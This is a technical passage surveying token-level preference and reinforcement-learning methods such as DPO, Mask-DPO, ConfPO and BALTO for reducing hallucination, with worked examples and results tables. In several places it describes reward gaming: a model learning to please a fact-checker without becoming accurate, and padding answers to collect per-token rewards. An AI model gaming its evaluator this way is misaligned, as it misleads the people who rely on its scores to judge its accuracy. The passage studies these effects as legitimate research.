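The unlikelihood experiments described above used models that are small and old by present standards. A related approach, unlearning, trains a model to stop producing particular output. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) applies it to invented software package names. These are convenient negative candidates because a program can check each name against a public registry.

For chat models, the survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) lists alignment after pre-training as one way to reduce hallucination, alongside retrieval, changes to decoding, and checking or correcting the response. OpenAI says that reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback and DPO have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Like the contrastive token loss, DPO raises the probability of one option relative to another, but it compares whole responses, and most of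 the tokens in a rejected response may be correct.

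## Preference and reinforcement objectives at the level of tokens

### The DPO loss

The DPO loss compares a preferred response (w) with a rejected one (l). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options. In this model, each response has a hidden score, called its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers w to l is σ(reward of w − reward of l). The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

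To do without a reward model, Rafailov and colleagues work backwards from the standard pipeline's goal of maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from an earlier model. The model that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to p_old × exp(reward/β), where p_old is the earlier model's probability. Solving for the reward gives β ln(p/p_old) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. The loss is therefore

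loss = −ln σ(u), where u = β × [ln(p(w)/p_old(w)) − ln(p(l)/p_old(l))]

It falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where the two stood in the earlier model.

Suppose "Canberra" and "Sydney" are complete answers and β is 0.1. Before training, the current and earlier models are identical, so u is 0 and the loss is 0.69, even though "Sydney" is three times as probable. The first step raises Canberra's logit by 0.05, lowers Sydney's by 0.05, and leaves the other two unchanged, as the contrastive token loss does. When the two answers become equally probable, the loss has fallen only to 0.64. A loss below 0.69 shows that the gap has moved in the right direction since training began, but not that "Canberra" leads, or even that its probability has risen.

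For longer responses, the log-probability is a sum over tokens, and so is the gradient. Training moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(−u) × [sum of ∇ ln p over the tokens of w − sum of ∇ ln p over the tokens of l]

where ∇ ln p is the direction that raises a token's probability fastest. Each token of the preferred response gets the same upward push as in cross-entropy training, scaled by βσ(−u), and each token of the rejected response gets that push in reverse. The factor σ(−u) shrinks as the gap widens. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that the factor is the same for every token within a response, so the loss has no means of singling out the token that made one response worse.

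### Two biographies that differ in one date

Suppose that a judge compares two short biographies:

- Preferred: "Marie Curie was born in 1867 in Warsaw. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry."
- Rejected: "Marie Curie was born in 1876 in Warsaw. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry."

Only "1876" is false, but DPO applies a downward push to every token of the second biography. Both biographies open with "Marie Curie was born in", so the upward and downward pushes on those words cancel exactly. If each year is one token, "1867" gets a push of +0.05 and "1876" gets −0.05. The prefixes differ after the year, so the later pushes don't cancel in the same way. If "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.80 after either date, its logit gets +0.01 after "1867" and −0.01 after "1876". The same happens with the Nobel Prizes, so the loss penalises a true birthplace and two true prizes along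 with the wrong date.

With a pair this similar, the damage should be small. The model uses the same parameters to predict "Warsaw" after either date, so the opposite updates largely cancel, though perhaps not completely. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained models on pairs that differed by small edits and found that ordinary DPO changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than their own method did. This drift coincided with repetitive and overlong output.

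Most pairs are much less alike, because developers usually sample two separate responses. The rejected biography might add that Curie discovered polonium, which the preferred one never mentions, so nothing offsets the penalty on that true statement. The preferred response can also contain errors. If it has nine true claims and one false one, and the rejected response has eight true and two false, DPO reinforces the false claim in the preferred response and penalises the eight true ones in the rejected response.

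### Building factuality pairs

A general preference judge may favour the longer or friendlier biography. To make the preference depend on truth, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, built pairs automatically:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, ten for a biography and six for a medical question.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each response into separate claims.
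3. Score each claim for truthfulness and average the scores.
4. Compare every pair of responses to the same prompt, mark the higher-scoring one as preferred, and discard ties.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set supplied up to 13,320 pairs without any human labels.

The researchers tried two ways of scoring a claim. The first follows the FActScore method and uses a small model to check whether Wikipedia supports the claim. The second needs no reference work. GPT-3.5 turns "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a language model answers 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that fall in the largest matching group.

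Like semantic entropy, this consistency score can't detect when a model is consistently wrong. Taken literally, it also depends only on the question, not on which answer the response gave. The invented Australian model would name Sydney about 12 times in 20, so a response that named Canberra and one that named Sydney would both score 0.60. The method therefore favours responses about subjects on which the model is consistent, which is useful only if the model also tends to be right about those subjects.

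The table gives the average number of claims per response for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The test covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions that were absent from training.

| Training | Biographies: true | Biographies: false | Biographies: share true | Medical: true | Medical: false | Medical: share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
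| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO, Wikipedia pairs | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, consistency pairs | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, training on the Wikipedia pairs cut false claims by more than half in biographies and by nearly half in medical answers, while the number of true claims rose. Training on the consistency pairs also cut false claims, but the number of true claims fell slightly.

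Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to build the Wikipedia pairs and to grade the results, so the model might have learned to score well on FActScore without becoming more accurate. They therefore hired people to check the answers of a Llama 1 model. These checkers rated 58.2% of the facts in its biographies as correct before this training and 84.6% after it. For medical answers, the share rose from 66.2% to 83.8%. This is good evidence that accuracy improved, but the subjects all had Wikipedia pages and the prompts were of the same two kinds as in training. The training also changed the model's style, with GPT-4 judging the tuned model less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons.

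*FLAME* (Lin et al., 2024), which found that fine-tuning on retrieved documents made a model less factual, also ranked ten biographies per person by FActScore and formed 45 pairs from them. Both studies left the DPO loss unchanged, so it still penalised true claims in a rejected biography.

### Masking true sentences

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove part of that penalty. An automatic annotator labels every sentence true or false, and the loss uses only the true sentences of the preferred response and the false sentences of the rejected one:

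u = β × [sum of ln(p/p_old) over true sentences of w − sum of ln(p/p_old) over false sentences of l]

For the Curie pair, the rejected sentence about Nobel Prizes is no longer penalised. One wrong year makes the whole sentence about her birth false, so that sentence is still penalised, and "Warsaw" takes the same penalty as before.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. For each question, they sampled several responses from the model and paired the responses with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences. On 177 questions about new topics, the share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% with ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with masking. ANAH-v2, which labelled the training sentences, also graded this test. When FActScore graded it instead, the share was 19.4% before training, 23.4% with ordinary DPO and 25.6% with masking.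 Masking's lead over ordinary DPO shrank from 9.1 points to 2.1.

The gain also carried over to biographies, which were not part of the training. On 183 requests, the average FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, close to the 40.5% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. But the number of true claims per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, whereas the larger Llama gave 23.6. Tian and colleagues' method, applied to the same small model, scored slightly lower than masking, at 38.0%, but gave more true claims, at 15.9 per biography. The two methods also used different fact-checkers to build their pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

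The source of the pairs affected the score more than the mask did. Training on pairs sampled from another model gave 59.4% on the original test. In a third version, the model had a reference document when writing the preferred responses but not the rejected ones. This should have made the preferred responses better, but the score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. The documents may also have introduced facts that the model hadn't learned, as in the fine-tuning experiments.

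Gu and colleagues argue that masking changes what the model knows as well as how often it states what it knows. They sampled 256 answers to each question from each model and kept the most accurate. The untrained model scored 81.0% and the trained one 94.1%, so the trained model was still more accurate when both had many attempts. Shorter answers could explain part of this gap, because they are more likely to be free of errors. In the main test, the trained model wrote about 4.0 sentences per answer and the untrained one 5.3.

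### Token methods tested on general preferences

Several methods work below the level of the sentence, but their main published tests measure helpfulness, style or other general qualities. The argument for these methods is that training lets a model drift only a limited amount from its earlier version. According to *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), any change on an unimportant token uses up some of that allowance without gaining any reward, so its method gives important tokens more weight.

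Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, or TDPO, found that DPO drifted much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. They measure drift with the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the earlier change that took "Canberra" from 0.20 to 0.40, it is about 0.10. TDPO adds up this divergence over all the positions in a response, calls the total D, and changes the loss to

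loss = −ln σ(u − δ), where δ = β × [D(l) − D(w)]

Large drift along the rejected response raises the loss. The rule is token-level only in that it measures drift at each position. It applies equally at "1876" and "Warsaw", so it can't direct the penalty to the error. Zeng and colleagues report that TDPO better balances preference and variety on film-review sentiment and single-turn dialogue. *TGDPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found TDPO's results very close to those of ordinary DPO on three general benchmarks.

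Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, select tokens by confidence. A token enters the loss only if

p(token) ≤ average token probability in its response

Improbable tokens were observed to have larger gradients and tend to mark where a response could have gone another way. The selection rule kept 40% to 49% of tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers to everyday instructions, the length-corrected win rate rose from 18.1% with DPO to 23.3% for one model and from 25.4% to 29.4% for another. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, the gains were at most about two points, while randomly selecting the same number of tokens did worse than using them all.

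ConfPO would select "1876" if the model had been unsure of the year, but it fails on a confident error. If the rejected answer is "Sydney." and the model gives "Sydney" 0.97 and the full stop 0.90, only the full stop is below the average of 0.935, so the penalty falls there. Lai and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained models not to go along with the mistakes of autistic children in simulated therapy. Only about 60% of the low-confidence tokens overlapped with the offending ones. Across three models, 68% to 73% of replies avoided the fault with ConfPO, against 79% to 87% with ordinary DPO and 88% to 92% with their own method. Their method compares two nearly identical responses and, in the rejected one, gives more weight to the words that differ and less to the words they share. The same rule would suit the Curie pair, but it needs a correct response that differs from the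 false one by only a few words.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley–Terry model to each position instead of to the whole response:

P(token t of w beats token t of l) = σ(S(prefix of w, token t of w) − S(prefix of l, token t of l))

Here S scores a token given everything before it, for example by the reward expected from continuing with that token. An additional weight corrects for differences between the two prefixes, since one may already be better than the other. For the Curie pair, the formula compares "1867" with "1876", and then "Warsaw" with "Warsaw". If the biographies had different wording, it might compare "Warsaw" with "the". The label at every position comes from the judgement on the whole response, so a true token in a rejected biography still counts as the loser. Nguyen and colleagues report better alignment and more varied output in tests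 of instruction following, helpfulness and harmlessness, and summarisation, but none of these tests measures whether the method reduces false statements.

### Reinforcement learning with token labels

Reinforcement learning can use labels on individual tokens directly, because it trains on responses that the model has just produced and has no need to pair them. The usual starting point is GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

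advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two responses in a group of eight contain no hallucination and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. Every token in the two good responses has an advantage of +1.73, which raises its probability, and every token in the other six has an advantage of −0.58, which lowers it.

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to remove departures from a supplied document, and they show that penalising whole responses is poorly suited to these errors. In Qwen3-8B's answers to financial questions, only 2.8% of tokens were hallucinated on average, but 94.7% of the groups of eight responses contained at least one faulty response. GRPO would penalise every token of a long, mostly correct answer because of one wrong percentage.

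BALTO finds and penalises the error in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the checkable claims from each response and compares them with the document.
2. For each unsupported claim, it marks the smallest set of tokens responsible. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that might be "11.4%" alone. If it can't isolate the error, it marks the whole claim.
3. The marked tokens get an advantage of −1. Tokens in supported claims get N⁻/N⁺, the number of marked tokens divided by the number of supported ones. All other tokens get 0.
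4. Training then proceeds as in GRPO, with these advantages in place of the shared one.

If the Curie biography with the wrong date had one marked token, "1876", and ten tokens in supported claims, the marked token would get an advantage of −1 and each of the ten would get +0.10. The advantages in a response sum to zero if it contains both kinds of token.

Li and colleagues say that this moves probability from hallucinated content to faithful content, which is true only loosely because probabilities sum to one separately at each position. Raising the probability of "Warsaw" at its own position does not make "1867" more likely where the model wrote "1876". A correct date gains probability directly only when the model samples it in a response that has an error somewhere else, since a response with no errors gets an advantage of 0. In a one-word answer, no supported token can offset the penalty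 for an error. If the document names Canberra, an answer of "Canberra" gets 0 and "Sydney" gets −1, which lowers Sydney's logit by 0.40 and raises Melbourne's by 0.15.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, BALTO's updates vary less than GRPO's if four times the average of (N⁻)² is smaller than the number of tokens in the response. Five wrong tokens in a 200-token response would satisfy this condition. Ten would not, although BALTO's updates could still vary less than GRPO's. On one benchmark, BALTO's average gradient was 0.020, compared with 0.145 to 0.214 for the methods with a response-level reward. Much of that difference must come from BALTO ignoring most of the tokens.

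### Why the credit has to balance

The balancing rule is meant to stop a model from exploiting token-level feedback in two ways. If training only penalises false tokens, the safest course is to state fewer facts, so answers may become shorter and less useful. A fixed reward for every true token lets the model gain by padding its answer with safe statements, which is also why BALTO gives no reward for an answer without errors.

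To test this, Li and colleagues replaced N⁻/N⁺ with fixed values. In the table, faithfulness is the percentage of Qwen3-8B's responses that contain no hallucination. Informativeness is a language model's judgement of whether the responses keep enough of the information in the untrained model's answers.

| Advantage for true tokens | RAGTruth: faithful | RAGTruth: informative | Financial questions: faithful | Financial questions: informative |
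|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (BALTO) | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| None | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 56.0 | 81.3 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Fixed at 1 | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

As the argument predicts, penalties alone made answers less informative, and fixed rewards made them more informative but less faithful. The argument doesn't explain two other results. The version with penalties alone was less faithful than BALTO, although a model that had only become more cautious should have made fewer errors. A reward of 0.3 also left the model less faithful than a reward of 1, although the smaller reward gives less incentive to pad answers.

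Faithfulness also depended on which tokens were penalised. On the financial questions, it fell from 92.5% to 82.4% when the penalty covered the whole false claim. Label errors lowered it too, to 87.5% when the researchers removed a fifth of the labels on false tokens, and to 76.5% when they marked a fifth of the true tokens as false. The second change affects many more tokens, because true tokens greatly outnumber false ones.

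### Results and the choice of fact-checker

Li and colleagues compared BALTO with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, two versions of GRPO and FSPO. One version of GRPO rewards only responses without errors, and the other rewards the share of correct claims. FSPO adjusts GRPO's advantages token by token after checking each step of a response. They didn't compare BALTO directly with RLFH, which turns scores for the truth and informativeness of each statement into token rewards, but the fixed rewards in their ablation imitate part of RLFH's design. ConFiQA, the third benchmark, supplies passages that conflict with known facts, so models score well on it by following the passage even when the passage is wrong. The table gives faithfulness and then informativeness for Qwen3-8B.

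| Training | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.2 / 68.0 | 56.2 / 66.7 | 48.1 / 70.7 |
| DPO | 72.8 / 84.0 | 52.4 / 11.6 | 41.4 / 60.2 |
| GRPO, all or nothing | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of correct claims | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| FSPO | 94.8 / 97.3 | 73.1 / 84.9 | 59.4 / 82.0 |
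| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO was the most faithful throughout. Its lead over the better version of GRPO was 6.4 points on RAGTruth but only 0.8 on the financial questions. Reinforcement learning against a fact-checker, with or without token labels, therefore produced most of the improvement over the untrained model.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both checked the claims during training and measured faithfulness afterwards. In a sample of 90 responses, human annotators agreed with 81.3% of its hallucination verdicts. A model trained against this checker could therefore raise its faithfulness score by learning to avoid sound claims that the checker wrongly flags. The ConFiQA accuracy test is more independent, since a program compares the final answer with a reference. BALTO scored 80.2% on this test, against 74.4% for the best competitor and 70.6% for the untrained model. With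 the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose only from 36.8% to 38.6%.

The paper multiplies faithfulness by informativeness, and BALTO gets the best combined score of any trained model in all six comparisons. Informativeness is measured against the untrained model, so that model's combined score is simply its faithfulness. By this measure, BALTO training made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, worse on two of the three benchmarks. Its score fell from 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and from 57.1 to 37.3 on the financial questions. These drops may overstate the harm if the judge counts a deleted falsehood as lost information, but only 42.1% of the trained model's financial answers kept enough of the original content.

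Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each benchmark and tested it on other questions from the same benchmark, so their results are most relevant to a company that wants a model to answer one kind of question from one kind of document and has a reliable checker for the answers. Gu and colleagues' biographies are a closer test for a general chatbot, and there the gain in accuracy came with fewer true claims.

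## Where the removed probability goes

The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so a penalty that lowers one must raise at least one other. The token that becomes more likely may not be the right answer.

Suppose a developer wants the Australian model to stop answering "Perth" and trains it only to lower ln p(Perth). This reverses the pushes of cross-entropy training towards "Perth". The push is p − 1 on Perth's logit and +p on each of the others, where p is the probability of the token being pushed. The table shows one step of size 1 for this penalty and for the same penalty applied to "Sydney".

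| Next token | Probability | Push, penalising Perth | New probability | Push, penalising Sydney | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.160 | +0.20 | 0.280 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.714 | −0.40 | 0.461 |
| Melbourne | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.114 | +0.15 | 0.200 |
| Perth | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.013 | +0.05 | 0.060 |

Penalising "Perth" makes the right answer, "Canberra", less likely and the leading wrong answer, "Sydney", more likely. Canberra's logit rises, but Sydney's rises three times as much, and the softmax total grows by a larger factor than Canberra's term. "Sydney" gains 0.114 in probability, about a third of it from "Perth" and the rest from "Canberra" and "Melbourne". A second step would leave "Canberra" at 0.11 and "Sydney" at 0.82. Penalising "Sydney" instead raises the probability of all three other cities.

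The difference lies in how probable the penalised token was to begin with. For a small step, another token i gains probability only if

p_i > (sum of the squares of all the probabilities) − p_neg

where p_neg is the probability of the penalised token. In this example the squares sum to 0.425. With "Perth" penalised, the threshold is 0.375, and only "Sydney" is above it. With "Melbourne" penalised it is 0.275, and again only "Sydney" gains. With "Sydney" penalised the threshold is below zero, so everything else gains. The threshold is highest when the penalised token is improbable and when the model has concentrated its probability on one favourite, because a concentrated distribution has a larger sum of squares.

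### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most probable output the squeezing effect. For a simple classifier with a softmax output, they prove that the penalised output always loses probability and that the most probable of the remaining outputs always gains. Among the others, probable outputs tend to rise and improbable ones to fall, more sharply if the distribution is concentrated or the penalised output was already unlikely.

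They illustrate this with a simulated classifier that has 50 classes and strongly favours a handful of them. When they penalised the favourite, class 11, the probability it lost went to the next most likely classes, 6, 9 and 10. When they penalised class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, the probability of class 11 rose and that of nearly every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10.

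Both conditions that make squeezing worse often hold for language models. Fine-tuning concentrates their probability on a few tokens, and the rejected responses in a preference dataset often come from people or other models, so the model being trained may assign them very low probability. Researchers call training on such responses off-policy, as opposed to on-policy training, which uses responses sampled from the model itself.

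The proof covers a penalty acting alone, whereas DPO also raises the probability of the preferred response. In longer responses, however, the penalty acts alone at every position of the rejected response after its wording diverges from the preferred one.

Ren and Sutherland therefore looked for squeezing in real training runs. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two preference collections. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, unrelated sentences and scrambled words. During DPO, all of these log-probabilities eventually fell, including those of the preferred responses.

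To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's top-ranked token after each prefix of the preferred response. The sum over a response rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. During ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the preferred response rose more slowly, from −130 to −90. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the probabilities of the other responses fall faster, as the theory predicts for a more concentrated model.

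These top-ranked tokens don't necessarily make a good response when strung together, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing explains why models trained for too long with DPO repeat themselves. For factual questions, the effect depends on which answer the model already favoured, because squeezing strengthens that answer. A model that gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.60 would become more accurate if training penalised "Perth". Squeezing is therefore most harmful on questions the model gets wrong.

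### Facts borrowed from another question

The same paper proposes an explanation for hallucinations in which a model answers one question with phrases or facts that belong to another. The explanation concerns supervised fine-tuning and doesn't involve a penalty.

Ren and Sutherland tested how training on one question affects another by measuring the probability of a training response paired with the wrong training question. The model never saw that pairing, but the response's log-probability still rose throughout fine-tuning, though more slowly than that of the right response. The log-probability of similar responses from outside the training set rose slightly at first and then fell. The continued rise therefore seems to come from training on those particular responses, not just from learning the general style of an answer.

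This is evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for how often it produces an error. The misplaced responses still had average log-probabilities below −100, so the model would almost never generate one in full. A single borrowed name or date could be much more likely than a whole response, but the experiment didn't count such borrowings in generated text. Ren and Sutherland call their explanation hypothetical. They connect it with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on unknown facts lowers accuracy, but the explanations based on guessing and forgetting also fit that finding.

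### When the preferred response loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the preference loss improves.

Suppose a preferred response has a log-probability of −10 before training and −14 afterwards, while the rejected response goes from −12 to −25. The gap between them widens from 2 to 11. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34, which looks like successful training even though the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely (e⁴ ≈ 54.6). The rejected response is more than 400,000 times less likely. The loss does not depend on which other responses gained the probability that these two lost.

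Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in different words. Razin and colleagues call it catastrophic if the probability goes to something much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

They produced both kinds in a very small experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with one word showing whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred words, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, with one preferred token and one rejected token. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

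| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", as well as another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", as well as other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
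| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as other forms of "sure" |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 did no harm, although it looks the most alarming. The tokenizer treats "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front as three different tokens, so probability could move between them without changing the answer. The harm came when the two options had similar meanings. For example, training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" could make it say "Yes". Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many examples or tokens, or the initial fine-tuning. In the experiment, displacement happened without many examples or long responses, and Razin and colleagues saw similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning.

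### The part played by similar responses

DPO can lower the probability of a preferred single token. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the prefix vector that all the logits share. If the logits could move independently, the preferred token would never lose probability. DPO moves the prefix vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so any token whose vector points the same way as that difference gains probability.

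An invented example with two-number vectors shows how "Yes" can gain probability. The vector for "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), and adding it to the prefix vector changes the three logits by −1, −3 and +3. "Never" is further from "Yes" than "No" is, so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes". If the model starts with "No" at 0.85, "Never" at 0.05 and "Yes" at 0.10, adding half the difference takes them to 0.53, 0.01 and 0.46. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but it has lost over a third of its probability. The example leaves out changes to the token vectors, which would push "No" up and "Never" down.

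For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity score, or CHES. It uses the prefix vectors at every position of each response:

CHES = (sum for preferred) · (sum for rejected) − (sum for preferred) · (sum for preferred)

If the preferred response's vectors sum to (3, 1) and the rejected response's sum to (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rejected response's vectors summed to (0, 3) instead, the score would be 3 − 10 = −7. Higher scores predict more displacement.

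They tested this by sorting the UltraFeedback collection by score and running DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses more in higher-scoring groups and raised it in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only the final vectors predicted displacement.

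That last result matters for factuality training, where a natural pair is two biographies that differ in one date. Their wording is almost identical, but similarity of wording turned out to be a poor guide. When two responses have nearly the same vectors, the two terms of the score almost cancel, so the score is near zero. A long rejected biography could make the score much higher, because the products of these vectors are nearly always positive and a longer response adds more of them. A developer would have to calculate the scores with the model in question, which takes one pass over the data.

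### How preference training reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues wanted to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. For each request in the SORRY-Bench collection, they sampled two responses from the model itself. A judge marked refusals as better than non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties.

After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models' rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test requests. Before training, the models refused so often that both sampled responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests. Training the models to prefer one refusal over the other reduced the probability of both, much as it had with "No" and "Never", and some of the lost probability moved to responses that complied.

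Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. The filtering therefore worked only when it removed at least 85% of the data. That may be acceptable for a narrow behaviour, where many pairs demonstrate the same behaviour, but a developer teaching thousands of separate facts would lose most of them.

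Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign, so these results don't imply that it usually makes models worse. A preference pair made of two wordings of "I don't know" resembles a pair of refusals and could in principle make guesses more likely, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Changes over the course of training

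A calculation for a single training step doesn't show the result of thousands of steps. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) accept the squeezing account for one update and for training that consists only of penalties. They object to extending it to methods such as DPO, where the positive and negative parts interact throughout training.

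Their method starts from the end. They collect the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, then go back to earlier checkpoints and calculate whether the next step would make those answers more or less likely. Because gradients add up, they can do this separately for the part of the loss that raises responses and the part that lowers them. They found a different pattern for each method:

- In negative preference optimisation (NPO), which only penalises unwanted responses, the penalties steadily moved the model towards its final answers.
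- In DPO, on prompts like those used in training, the positive part did most of this work and the negative part made no clear contribution.
- In DPO, on a related but different set of prompts, the positive part led early in training while the negative part pulled the other way. Later they swapped roles.
- In GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning method, the negative part consistently pulled away from the final answers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that it keeps the model trying alternatives.

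Lowering the probability of the final answers is not necessarily harmful. When the researchers removed the negative part of DPO early in training, or the positive part late, the model won fewer comparisons. But a version that shifts gradually from the positive part to the negative one beat ordinary DPO on a test of everyday instructions. This schedule ends with penalties alone, which the squeezing analysis would suggest avoiding. DPO's weighting, which shrinks as the gap between the responses widens, may limit the harm.

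The probe measures movement towards the finished model's answer, whether or not that answer is true. If training ended with "Sydney", a step towards "Sydney" would count as movement towards the endpoint. Squeezing may also be more common than the results suggest. A penalty could push the model towards its most probable answer at every step, but if that answer early in training differs from the final one, the probe would record the early pushes as movement away from the endpoint. Wang and colleagues' evidence is a good reason not to predict the outcome of a long run from a single step, but it doesn't refute the displacement that Razin and colleagues measured after whole runs of DPO.

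Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the earlier analysis to GRPO. It describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which correct responses gain little probability or even lose some. The proposed remedy identifies tokens in wrong responses that training shouldn't penalise, and it improved average scores on mathematics tests. This method would suit a long answer with one false date, but the tests measured problem solving, not factual recall.

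### Remedies that change the preference loss

Several methods add protection for the preferred response. The simplest adds a cross-entropy term on that response to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues published in 2024, applies an extra penalty only when the preferred response falls below its probability in the earlier model:

u = β × [ln(p(w)/p_old(w)) − ln(p(l)/p_old(l)) − λ × max(0, ln(p_old(w)/p(w)))]

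Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead reduce the weight of the rejected response by a factor f between 0 and 1:

u = β × [ln(p(w)/p_old(w)) − f × ln(p(l)/p_old(l))]

The next table applies each loss to the earlier example, with β = 0.1. In that example, the log-probability of the preferred response fell from −10 to −14, and that of the rejected response fell from −12 to −25. If a loss increases, it penalises this change.

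| Loss | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus 0.1 × cross-entropy | 1.69 | 1.74 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the added cross-entropy term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals further. For factual training, the term also brings back the problems of fine-tuning on references that are false or unknown to the model.

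DPO-Positive adds a penalty only when the preferred response's probability falls below its starting value. The penalty doesn't control how probability moves among the other answers. If "Canberra" stayed at 0.20 while "Perth" fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the penalty would be zero even if "Sydney" gained the whole 0.04.

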